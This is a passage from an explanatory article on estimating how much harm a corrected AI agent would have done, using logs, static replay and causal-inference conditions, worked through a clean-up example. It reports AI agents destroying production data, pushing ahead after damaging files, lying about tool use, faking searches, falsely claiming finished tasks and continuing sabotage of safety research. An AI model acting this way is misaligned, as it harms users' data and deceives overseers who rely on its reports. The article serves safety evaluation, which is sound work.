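# Estimating counterfactual harm from agents whose actions shape their own later inputs

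## What does it mean to ask what harm a corrected agent would have done?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. Agents now edit code, manage cloud servers and make payments, and some delete data or spend money that they should have left alone. After such a failure, the developer usually changes the agent. The developer, a regulator or an injured customer may then want to know how much harm the changed agent would have done in the same job. That amount is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns runs that never took place, and it is hard to estimate because an agent's early actions affect what it encounters later. The flawed agent's records contain many situations that it created and that a better agent might never have reached.

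### One job, step by step

Suppose a company tells an agent to remove old test data from its server. The agent can first check which database the server's settings point to, or it can run the clean-up command without checking. The command returns a status report. If the settings pointed to the wrong database, the report lists missing tables that the company's web shop needs, and the agent must either continue the job or stop to ask a person.

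A *run*, or trajectory, is one complete pass through this job, from the request to the final state of the company's data. The agent's *history* at each decision is everything it has seen and done in the run so far. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) writes the history at step t as h_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The *policy*, π, is the rule that turns a history into an action. The *horizon* is the number of decisions in a run, which is two here and often far more in practice. A *log* is a collection of recorded runs, and the *logged agent* is the one that produced them.

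A policy may be random, so π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. To examine this randomness, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported agent failures offline and ran current models on them. For each of 208 sessions with harm, they returned to the point just before the model's first harmful action and had it choose again five times from the same history. They classed only 14 of the 208 as rare slips, in which the model mostly chose something harmless on the repeats. A policy also covers more than the model, because changing the standing instructions or the available tools changes the probabilities.

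An agent's early actions can change the effect of a later action, even when the later action stays the same. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes a case from February 2026. He was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that records the resources it manages in a state file. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform started to create duplicates of existing resources. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old machine, and the agent unpacked it. This replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the production infrastructure of his course platform. The agent then ran "terraform destroy", which took down the platform and the database that held 2.5 years of student submissions. Amazon restored the database a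 day later from a snapshot that Grigorev could not see. With the newer state file in place, the same command would have removed temporary duplicates.

### The quantity to estimate

Let Y be 1 if a run ends in harm and 0 if it does not. The expected harm under a policy is

H(π) = E_π[Y],

the average of Y over the runs that π itself would produce. With Y defined this way, H(π) is a harm rate; with Y measured in money or lost records, the same formula gives an average loss. The *corrected agent* is the changed agent under evaluation, and *excess harm* is H(logged) − H(corrected). It is negative if the correction made things worse.

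In reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from the results of their actions, this task is called off-policy evaluation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as estimating the value of a target policy from data logged under a different one. Papers in the field usually call the logged agent's rule the behaviour policy.

The small π under the E means that the corrected agent gets its own histories, including whatever the world would have done in response to its actions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that regret, a standard measure in its field, leaves these responses out. The paper studies a player who acts repeatedly against an opponent who sets the loss for each action. Regret compares the player's losses with those of some other sequence of actions, but keeps the opponent's reactions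 to the original sequence, which the paper calls "not a feasible situation". In one of its examples, every action from round two onwards brings a loss of 1 if the player opened with a certain move and 0 otherwise. A player who opened with that move loses in every later round whatever it does, so its regret is zero, although a different opening would have led to no losses at all. The paper's replacement, *policy regret*, counts the whole difference. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same idea to opponents who adapt to a player's recent policies. Excess harm is a comparison of this kind, with one named agent in place of the best alternative.

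Wang and colleagues estimate a close relative of it. They keep the model fixed and change the environment:

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where h is the harm, H is the hazard that a news report blames (a test suite that shares the live database, say), and "do" marks that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of merely observing it. For excess harm the roles swap: the environment stays as it is and the evaluator sets the agent.

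### Rates and single runs

H(π) is the answer to a *rate question*: over many runs, how often would the corrected agent cause harm? A customer who lost data in one run probably cares more about the *single-run question* of whether the harm in that run would still have happened with the corrected agent in charge.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) separates the question of whether something can cause an effect from the question of whether it did so in a particular case, and illustrates the difference with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. To win, they had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the individual plaintiff. The court left the general claim open only for the highest dose, and it found that the two test cases had not established the individual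 claim. Dawid and Musio find the individual question odd because everyone agrees that the woman took the drug and fell ill, and only the relation between the two events is unknown. They argue that questions about rates need no counterfactuals. That seems right for agents too, since someone could run the corrected agent and count its failures. This method can't show what the corrected agent would have done in a particular past run, because that run is already over.

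Equal survival rates can hide different effects on individuals. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give 80% survival, so a trial that only counts survivors cannot distinguish them. The first treatment kills nobody, but in their model half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without it.

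A simulator must meet a stricter standard to answer a question about a single run. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that two simulated runs can each look plausible and still fail as a counterfactual pair, because hidden background factors differ between them. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) asks the single-run question about a language-model agent, namely what would have happened in the same episode, under the same conditions, if the user had worded the request differently.

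### An example with a known answer

The clean-up job, cut down to two decisions and given invented probabilities, makes a test case whose true answer anyone can compute.

The agent either checks its target or skips the check. The system ends up damaged with probability 0.1 after a check and 0.5 after a skip. The status report correctly shows whether the system is damaged, and the agent then continues or asks a person. If the system is sound, harm follows with probability 0.02 whatever the agent does. If it is damaged, harm follows with probability 0.4 if the agent continues and 0.1 if it asks. The first action has no influence beyond its effect on the system's state. The log records both actions, the system's state and the outcome.

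| Decision | Logged agent | Corrected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the target | 20% | 100% |
| Asks when the system is damaged | 50% | 100% |
| Pushes on when the system is sound | 90% | 100% |

Both of the logged agent's bad habits have counterparts in real agents, though there is little evidence of how common they are. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents read the wrong set of files in roughly 22% to 33% of code-writing tasks, but its measure also counts agents that read more than they needed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging users' files. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was clear, it pushed ahead as if nothing had gone wrong. People seldom write a report when an agent stops in time, so the share among all damaged systems could be much lower.

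The logged agent leaves the system damaged in 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 42% of runs. It asks in half of those runs and pushes on in the other half. The corrected agent always checks, so it meets a damaged system in 10% of runs and asks in all of them. Multiplying each share of runs by its chance of harm gives the true rates.

| Situation and response | Chance of harm | Logged: share of runs | Logged: harm | Corrected: share of runs | Corrected: harm |
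|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged, pushes on | 0.40 | 21% | 8.40% | 0% | 0% |
| Damaged, asks | 0.10 | 21% | 2.10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Sound, either response | 0.02 | 58% | 1.16% | 90% | 1.80% |
| All runs | | 100% | **11.66%** | 100% | **2.80%** |

Excess harm is therefore 8.86 percentage points, or 886 more harmful runs in every 10,000. The corrected agent does slightly more harm in sound systems than the logged agent, but only because it encounters more of them.

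A handful of trial runs would not reveal the gap, because the logged agent gets through 15 runs without any harm about 16% of the time (0.8834¹⁵). When none of 15 sessions in their own experiments ends in harm, Wang and colleagues still put the upper 95% limit on the harm rate at about 20%.

### Which corrected agent?

The answer depends on what "corrected" means. If the developer repairs only the checking habit and the agent still proceeds in half of damaged systems, the harm rate is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 4.3%. If the agent still skips most checks but always asks when it finds damage, the rate is 0.42 × 0.1 + 0.58 × 0.02 = 5.36%. Separately, the two repairs reduce the harm rate by 7.36 and 6.30 percentage points, but together they reduce it by only 8.86, because an agent that always checks leaves few damaged systems where asking could prevent harm. There is therefore no single correct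 way to split the excess harm between the two faults.

Real corrections differ at least as much. Wang and colleagues tested several on the rebuilt incidents that each model had repeated most often, where harm had occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. Restating the user's rule left harm at 67% to 80%. Adding a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but left it as high as 62% for other models. Developers can also replace the model. On a broader set of 63 rebuilt incidents, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five older test models. Some corrections are combined. OpenAI found that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's own edits. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting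 edits, and it also added instructions to the surrounding software. An evaluator of "the corrected Codex" has to decide whether that means the new model, the new instructions or both.

An evaluator might also compare the agent with no agent at all, but then has to specify what happens to the job. If an employee would have done the clean-up and caused harm 1% of the time, even the corrected agent causes harm 1.8 percentage points more often than the employee. If nobody would have done it, the server might have run out of space. Richens and colleagues hold that any question about harm includes a comparison action, which need not be "do nothing". In their examples, a patient dies untreated. If a doctor failed to give the standard treatment, the natural comparison is with that treatment, so the omission counts as harmful. If a passer-by with no duty of care walked on, the comparison is with no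 treatment, so the harm is zero. Data cannot settle which comparison is appropriate, so an evaluator has to name the corrected agent before estimating anything.

### What the evaluator has to work with

Some evaluators can return the environment to an earlier state and run an agent from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) relies on this when it replaces one step of a failed run and reruns the later steps to find replacements that turn the failure into a success. This is often possible for coding tasks in a disposable container, but not when the agent has sent a payment to a stranger.

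Others have a log and a simulator, either programmed by hand or learned from the log. Liu and colleagues train a model to generate observations one step at a time, and the new agent acts on each one. Wang and colleagues also use simulations, rebuilding incidents from public reports without the companies' logs. Of their 108 rebuilds, 12 never reproduced the harm, mostly because the reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step.

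Many evaluators have only the log. Running a new agent live costs money and, as Liu and colleagues note, may cause irreversible side effects. For the clean-up job, such an evaluator might have 10,000 recorded runs, about 1,166 of them harmful, and need to work out that a new agent, which produced none of these runs, would have caused 280 harmful ones.

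## Why not put the corrected agent through the old agent's log, one step at a time?

An evaluator who has only a log can still see how the corrected agent reacts to the situations in it. The evaluator cuts off a recorded history just before one of the logged agent's actions and lets the corrected agent choose that action instead. A person or a grading program judges the choice, and the evaluator moves on to the next history. This procedure, called *static replay*, takes few resources and is safe because nobody carries out the chosen action. But the logged agent's behaviour still determines which situations come up, and the test stops before the corrected agent's choice has any effect.

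### The clean-up job, replayed

In the log of 10,000 clean-up runs, about 4,200 status reports show a damaged system. The evaluator gives the corrected agent all 10,000 reports, and it asks a person in every one of the 4,200 damaged cases. To turn this into a harm rate, the evaluator looks up what happened when the logged agent asked in a damaged system. It did so in about 2,100 runs, and 210 of those ended in harm, or 10%. In the 5,800 sound systems, 2% of runs ended in harm. The estimate is therefore

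0.42 × 0.10 + 0.58 × 0.02 = 5.36%,

or 536 harmful runs, when the corrected agent would really have caused 280. The corrected agent takes the blame for damage that it would mostly have prevented by checking its target first. A longer log does not help, because a million runs would only give the same wrong answer more precisely.

The evaluator could replay the first decision instead. The corrected agent always checks at this step. The logged agent checked in about 2,000 runs, and 4.3% of those ended in harm, which gives the estimate. This is also too high, because the logged agent made the second decision in those runs and continued in half of the damaged systems.

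| Method | Share of systems damaged | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the second decision | 42% | 5.36% |
| Replay the first decision, then use the logged outcomes | 10% | 4.30% |
| Subtract both improvements from the logged rate | – | −2.00% |
| Truth for the corrected agent | 10% | 2.80% |

Replaying one step measures a hybrid agent, which makes that one decision like the corrected agent and all the others like the logged agent. Each of the two estimates is therefore correct for an agent with only one of its two faults repaired. Adding the two improvements together doesn't give the corrected agent's improvement either. They sum to 13.66 percentage points, more than the logged agent's whole harm rate of 11.66%, which would give the corrected agent an impossible harm rate of −2%.

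### When replay is exact, and which way it errs

For the last decision in a run, the error has a simple form. Let p_log(h) be the share of logged runs that arrive at history h, and p_cor(h) the share of the corrected agent's own runs that would arrive there. Let g(h) be the chance of harm once the corrected agent acts at h. Static replay averages g over the logged agent's shares, so

error = Σ_h [p_log(h) − p_cor(h)] × g(h).

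In the clean-up job, g is 0.10 for a damaged system and 0.02 for a sound one. The logged agent leaves damage in 42% of runs and the corrected agent in 10%, so the error is 0.32 × 0.08, or 2.56 percentage points, which is the gap between 5.36% and 2.80%.

The error is zero if both agents meet the same mix of situations. They always do when each run has only one decision, as with an agent that sorts a single email and stops. They also do when the correction changes nothing before the step under test, or when earlier actions don't affect what comes next. The error is also zero if the situations differ but are equally dangerous for the corrected agent. If asking a person removed all the extra risk of a damaged system, g would be 0.02 in every situation, and replay would correctly give 2%.

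Whether replay overestimates or underestimates harm depends on which agent produced the log. A careless agent gets into more dangerous situations than the corrected agent would, so its log makes the corrected agent look worse than it is, while a more careful agent's log makes it look better. Suppose the log came from the agent that always checks, and the company wants to replace it with a cheaper one that checks 20% of the time but always asks about damage. Replaying the second decision gives the cheaper agent a harm rate of 2.8%, about half its true rate of 5.36%. A correction with a side effect can cause the same kind of underestimate. If training the flawed agent to ask also made it stop checking, its true harm rate would be 6%, but a replay of its old log would still give 5.36%.

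Starting a model from an existing log is useful when the evaluator wants to know how it behaves after inheriting a bad run. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues put Claude models into runs whose earlier steps had begun to undermine the research, and found that the models continued the sabotage in between 0% and 7% of cases. Such continuation tests don't measure how often a model would get into a bad run itself.

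### OpenAI's forecasts from old conversations

OpenAI has tested static replay on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call their version Deployment Simulation. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments in the GPT-5 series. To forecast how a new model would behave, they took conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write only the next response. A grading model then labelled that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. Once the new model was in use, the same grading model measured how often each kind actually occurred.

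To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, the team had it answer in conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. The team revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but froze them before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Replay predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe response to any test prompt, so the rates were tied. Without extremism, replay's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out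 of 10.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Before seeing the outcomes, the team committed to testing whether replay would beat a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. A forecast scored worse the less probable it made the observed number of cases. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better than the simple forecast's (p = 0.66).

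| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Replay did show that lies about tools had tripled, which the simple forecast was bound to miss because of how it was constructed.

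Many rates barely changed between the two models, and in those cases the old rate is already a good estimate of the new one. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay was closer than the old rate in 8. This matters for a corrected agent, because a correction is supposed to change something. However, nobody knows which categories will change that much until the new model is in use, so a developer can't decide in advance to trust replay only for those.

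### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the test setup differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The ratio of forecast to reality then splits into two factors:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's own histories) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own histories ÷ actual rate).

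The first factor measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's histories. The second measures the effect of the environment, since the model and conversations are now the right ones and only the setup differs. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment accounts for at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that the software generating the responses differed from the production system, and it has since fixed this.

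Any evaluator who can replay the logged agent can make the same check. In the clean-up job, replaying the logged agent on its own histories should give 11.66%. If it gives 6%, the setup is faulty, and the estimate for the corrected agent is suspect too. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because the logged histories are by definition the right ones for the logged agent but may not be for the corrected agent.

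The result about old histories is encouraging for chat. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. In the team's early experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

There are good reasons not to expect the same of long agent runs. The graders looked at one response at a time, so they could not hold a model responsible for damage that began three responses earlier. Much of a chat history is the user's own words, and a user with a tax question will probably ask it whichever model is answering, but an agent's history is largely the results of its own actions. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are also successive models from one series, whereas a developer may correct the very behaviour that creates an agent's later situations. The forecasting study excluded traffic from Codex,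 OpenAI's coding agent, and conversations with file attachments. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness when a model gains substantially new abilities to act.

The difference grows with the length of the run. If the corrected agent had an independent 5% chance of departing from the logged choice at each step, about 60% of its runs would still match the logged choices after 10 steps, but only 0.6% would after 100. The logged histories may stay useful for longer than this suggests, because many departures are harmless and some lead back to the same state. Still, OpenAI notes that a single agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, and it has begun using another model to simulate the tools' replies for its own coding agents.

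There is some evidence that replay does worse on behaviour related to agent work. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories they considered closest to agent work, including false claims to have finished a task, than for the rest. This comparison does not isolate the effect of old histories, because the conversations were also two to three years out of date and several of the six categories involve tools, where an unfaithful environment does the most harm.

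### What happens when agents inherit their own mistakes

A more direct test is to give the same agent the same task with two different histories. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChainSWE*, using 100 chains of about three real software bugs each, where the fixes change overlapping code. In one condition, the researchers reset the code before every bug and applied the human developers' correct fixes to all the earlier ones. This is close to static replay, except that each step is a whole bug fix and skilled developers replace the logged agent. In the other condition, the agent worked on the code as its own earlier fixes had left it.

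Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context, success fell from 58.9% of bugs in the clean condition to 36.5% in the other. Both conditions start from the same code, and the drop appeared only after the first bug. GPT-5.5 fixed 61.2% of first bugs in the clean condition and 62.5% in the other, but for third bugs it fixed 75.9% and 28.2%. Later bugs were therefore no harder in themselves, and an evaluator who used only the clean histories would have concluded that the agent improved as the work went on.

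In the simplest setup, 48% of the failures on second and third bugs were on bugs that the same model had fixed from the clean state. Some of these failures must be bad luck, since a model can fail a task it solved on another attempt. When Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to one shared file, the cause was usually an earlier fix that had changed too little. In one case, the developers had changed five files but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and a later fix then failed even though its own edit was right. Letting the agent keep its notes from earlier bugs hardly helped, with average success at 36.9%.

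The gap may be somewhat larger here than in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only chains in which another model had solved more than half of the bugs from the clean state. The gap also depends heavily on the outcome measured. The share of chains with every bug fixed fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. When an agent gets every fix right, the code it inherits from itself is about as good as the developers' code, so clean histories are a fair substitute. They are a poor substitute in runs that already contain a mistake, which an evaluator of harm is likely to care about most.

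### When a good step does not look good

In *ChainSWE*, the error comes from giving the agent a history it did not produce. The other shortcut, stopping after one action, causes errors when an action's value depends on what the agent does next.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small language model before and after training that rewarded it for completing whole tasks. They collected situations from both versions' runs and sampled 16 next actions from each version in every situation. The trained version's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a simple grid game. But over whole runs, with eight attempts and the full number of turns, it solved 59.0% of the coding tasks, up from 48.3% before training, and 72.4% of the FrozenLake games, up from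 61.6%. An evaluator who relied on step scores would therefore have chosen the untrained version, even though it solved fewer tasks.

Much of the advantage seems to lie in recovering from errors. When the researchers inserted a wrong action and let each version carry on, the trained one succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake games and the untrained one in 38.6%. In the coding task, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%. The FrozenLake step score could not reflect this skill because it rated each move assuming perfect play afterwards. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097.

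For harm, though, the lower step scores may be the more important finding. Recovery takes time, and when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a quarter of the turns, the trained version was no better than the untrained one on any of four tasks. Recovery also requires that the mistake can be undone, so an agent that makes slightly worse choices and repairs them well may be fine for writing code but is a bad choice for deleting databases. Whole-run success and step quality can therefore rank agents differently, and neither measures the rate of harm.

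Search agents offer a simple example of a step whose value appears only later. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) asked an agent for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The question can't be answered from this passage alone, so the passage is worthless on a static test, but the agent needed it to learn whom to search for next.

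The researchers measured this kind of usefulness by deleting one document at a time and re-running the rest of the search. Over 23,322 cases, static usefulness and the effect of deletion had a rank correlation of −0.026, which is practically zero. This correlation alone is not enough to conclude that the two are unrelated.

Only 3.3% of the documents improved the static reader's answer, so there was little variation to correlate. Deleting a document also made the final answer slightly better on average, which suggests that part of the measured effect is noise, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero. A second static measure, built from search-engine scores, varied more and gave a similar result, but all the figures come from one small model. The Hawaii case shows how a static test can go wrong, but we can infer little from the correlation about how often this happens.

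### The same problem in self-driving cars

Self-driving car researchers ran into these errors years earlier. In *open-loop* testing, a driving model receives recordings of someone else's drive, and the evaluator compares its planned movements with what the driver did. In *closed-loop* testing, the model steers a simulated car and has to deal with the results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says the two disagree first because open-loop tests use situations from the expert's drive, while closed-loop tests use situations the model itself created.

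Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* and compared their steering errors on recorded drives with their success in a simulator. Among the better half of the models, the correlation had a strength of only 0.39 out of a possible 1. Two models had similar steering errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. Adding recordings from cameras that pointed left and right raised the correlation's strength to 0.77. These views resemble what a car sees after turning away from the expert driver's path, so the test included some situations that a worse driver would get into.

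On a later benchmark, open-loop and closed-loop testing ranked two planners in opposite orders. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports that a learned planner scored 86 out of 100 in open-loop testing and 54 in closed-loop testing with reactive traffic. A simple rule-based planner scored 38 and 77 on the same tests. In one example, the learned planner predicted the human driver's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated until it left the road. The rule-based planner drove safely but lost points in the open-loop test because it chose a different lane from the human.

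Newer open-loop tests check whether a planned movement would cause a collision or leave the road, instead of measuring how far it is from the human driver's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that one such score ranked eight driving systems almost as a closed-loop test did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The older distance measure showed no significant relation to the closed-loop results among seven systems. Judging an action by its likely consequences is therefore an improvement, although eight systems is a small sample, and some ranked differently in the two tests. One very cautious system came third in the open-loop ranking but fifth in the closed-loop one, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

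Estimating harm also requires more than ranking the agents correctly. In the clean-up job, replaying the second decision gives the right ranking, with harmful runs at 5.36% for the corrected agent and 11.66% for the logged one. But the difference implies that the correction prevents 630 harmful runs in every 10,000, when the true number is 886.

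## When does a log contain the answer?

Replaying single steps gives the wrong harm rate for the corrected agent, but the clean-up log contains the figures needed to calculate the right one. In that log, damage followed 10% of checks, and harm occurred in 10% of damaged systems where the agent asked and in 2% of sound ones. The true rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 2.8%. This calculation is valid because the example satisfies three conditions. If a real log violates one of them, recording more runs of the same kind does not help.

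### The three conditions

Let H_t be the history at step t, A_t the logged agent's action at that step, and Y(a_1, …, a_T) the outcome a run would have if the agent took actions a_1 to a_T. Every possible sequence of actions has an outcome, but the log records only the outcome of the sequence the agent took.

*Consistency* means that the logged outcome is the one that belongs to the logged actions:

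if (A_1, …, A_T) = (a_1, …, a_T), then Y = Y(a_1, …, a_T).

The same must hold for the observations along the way. Consistency fails when one label covers different actions. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* notes that in medicine, consistency requires the same dose and route of a drug each time. For the clean-up agent, "checks the target" must mean the same thing in the log and in the corrected agent. If the logged agent opened the settings file and the corrected agent only looks up the server's name, the logged 10% damage rate may not apply to the new check. Consistency also fails if the company has since changed the clean-up tool, or if a website blocks one model and admits another.

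*No hidden common cause* means that, among runs with the same history, the logged agent's choice is unrelated to what would happen next under any actions:

A_t ⟂ {O_{t+1}(a), …, Y(a)} | H_t, for every step t and every sequence of actions a,

where O is an observation and ⟂ means "is independent of". Statisticians call this sequential exchangeability or ignorability. Lecture slides from the University of Washington explain it as a randomised assignment at each time point among patients with the same recorded history.

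*Overlap* means that the logged agent sometimes did what the corrected agent would do:

π_log(a | h) > 0 whenever π_cor(a | h) > 0, for every history h that the corrected agent could reach.

The logged agent can be careless most of the time, as long as it is occasionally careful in the right situations. A tiny probability of being careful is enough in principle, but it makes estimates very noisy. When all three conditions hold, a result by the statistician James Robins expresses the harm rate entirely in terms of logged quantities. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* restates this result.

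### What the log has to record

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) says that the assumption of no hidden common causes can't be tested and, in practice, is always wrong to some extent. Doctors, for example, notice things that never reach a patient's record. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that even automated systems in technology companies act on features that nobody logs.

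A developer of a language-model agent can ensure that the second condition holds by logging the agent's complete input. The model computes probabilities from that input, and the software uses them to draw an action at random. The random draw doesn't depend on the state of the server, so the condition holds however much the environment conceals from the agent. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, use "unconfounded" for this case, in which the environment has hidden parts but the logged agent acts only on information that is also in the log.

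A complete log has to include retrieved documents, tool descriptions and anything the agent remembers from earlier jobs. Suppose the log omits the agent's memory file, which contains a warning that a certain customer's settings are unreliable. The agent then checks more often on the servers where damage is likely, so checking appears less useful than it is. A supervisor who takes over when a job looks dangerous causes the same problem if the log records the supervisor's actions as the agent's. If the log instead records the takeover as an event, the evaluator can treat the supervisor as part of the environment and estimate harm with the same supervision in place.

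Routing can also distort the estimate when a log mixes runs from different models. For example, a dispatcher might send difficult jobs to a stronger model that usually checks. This is harmless if the dispatcher chooses at random or uses only the logged request, but not if it also uses other information. Mixed logs are probably common, and Liu and colleagues design their method for logs from an unknown mixture of models, prompts and agent versions.

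When jobs are routed to models at random, the evaluator should leave the model's name out of the analysis. *Causal Inference* gives a parallel case of two hospitals, one that treats 99% of its patients and one that treats 1%. If the hospital affects the outcome only through the treatment, adjusting for it removes no bias and can make the estimate highly variable. Similarly, the clean-up agent's 20% checking rate might come from two versions, one that always checks and handles a random fifth of jobs, and one that never checks. Overlap then holds for the two versions combined, but not within either one.

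Many models also write private reasoning before they act. An evaluator could count this text as part of the action, but the logged agent would then need some chance of writing the corrected agent's reasoning word for word. It is usually better to count only the visible action and average over the reasoning r:

π(a | h) = Σ_r π(r | h) × π(a | h, r).

The evaluator can leave the agent's reasoning out of the action if the reasoning draws only on the logged input and affects the world only through the action. If a monitoring program reads the reasoning and stops suspicious runs, the reasoning also affects the outcome through the monitor, so the evaluator has to count it as part of the action. Reasoning that the agent carries forward to later steps does not create a hidden common cause, but it makes the probabilities of later actions harder to compute, because the agent's earlier actions are evidence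 of what it was thinking.

### An alarm that the log leaves out

A variant of the clean-up job shows how much one omission from the log can matter. In half of the damaged systems, the agent receives an alarm that the log doesn't record. The alarm indicates worse damage, and the agent asks more often when it receives one.

| Damaged systems | Agent asks | Harm after asking | Harm after pushing on |
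|---|---|---|---|
| With alarm | 80% | 15% | 60% |
| Without alarm | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Rates in the log | 50% | 13% | 28% |
| True rates if the agent always did this | – | 10% | 40% |

Four-fifths of the runs in which the agent asked had an alarm, so their logged harm rate is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%. A fifth of the runs in which it pushed on had one, so their rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. The difference between the logged rates is 15 percentage points, but asking actually reduces the harm rate by 30 points.

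For the corrected agent, the estimate rises only from 2.8% to 3.1%, because this agent seldom encounters damage. For an agent that still skips most checks but always asks, the estimate rises from 5.36% to 6.62%. A log that included the alarm would remove both errors. If the log omits the alarm, no statistical test can reveal the problem, because a world with no alarm would produce the same log if asking led to harm 13% of the time and pushing on led to harm 28% of the time.

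The bias can also make a bad action look good. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, imagine traffic footage in which rested drivers go faster than tired ones and have fewer accidents. The footage doesn't show who is tired, so a naive evaluator would conclude that fast driving is safe.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

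An evaluator who can't rule out a hidden cause can assume a limit on its strength and report every harm rate that remains possible. In *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, Bruns-Smith (2022) assumes that knowing the hidden cause multiplies or divides the odds of an action given the recorded history alone by at most Γ. The agent asks at odds of 4 to 1 with the alarm, 1 to 4 without it and 1 to 1 overall, so the alarm has Γ = 4. Namkoong and colleagues instead compare the odds with the alarm directly to the odds without it, which gives Γ = 16 for the same alarm, so a reported Γ can't be interpreted without its definition.

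Under Bruns-Smith's definition with Γ = 4, each logged run in which the agent asked could stand for 0.625 to 2.5 runs. Counting every harmful run 2.5 times gives the highest possible harm rate after asking, 13% × 2.5 = 32.5%. Counting each one 0.625 times gives the lowest, 8.1%. In both cases, the harmless runs make up the rest.

| Assumed limit Γ | Harm after asking | Corrected agent's harm rate |
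|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 13% | 3.10% |
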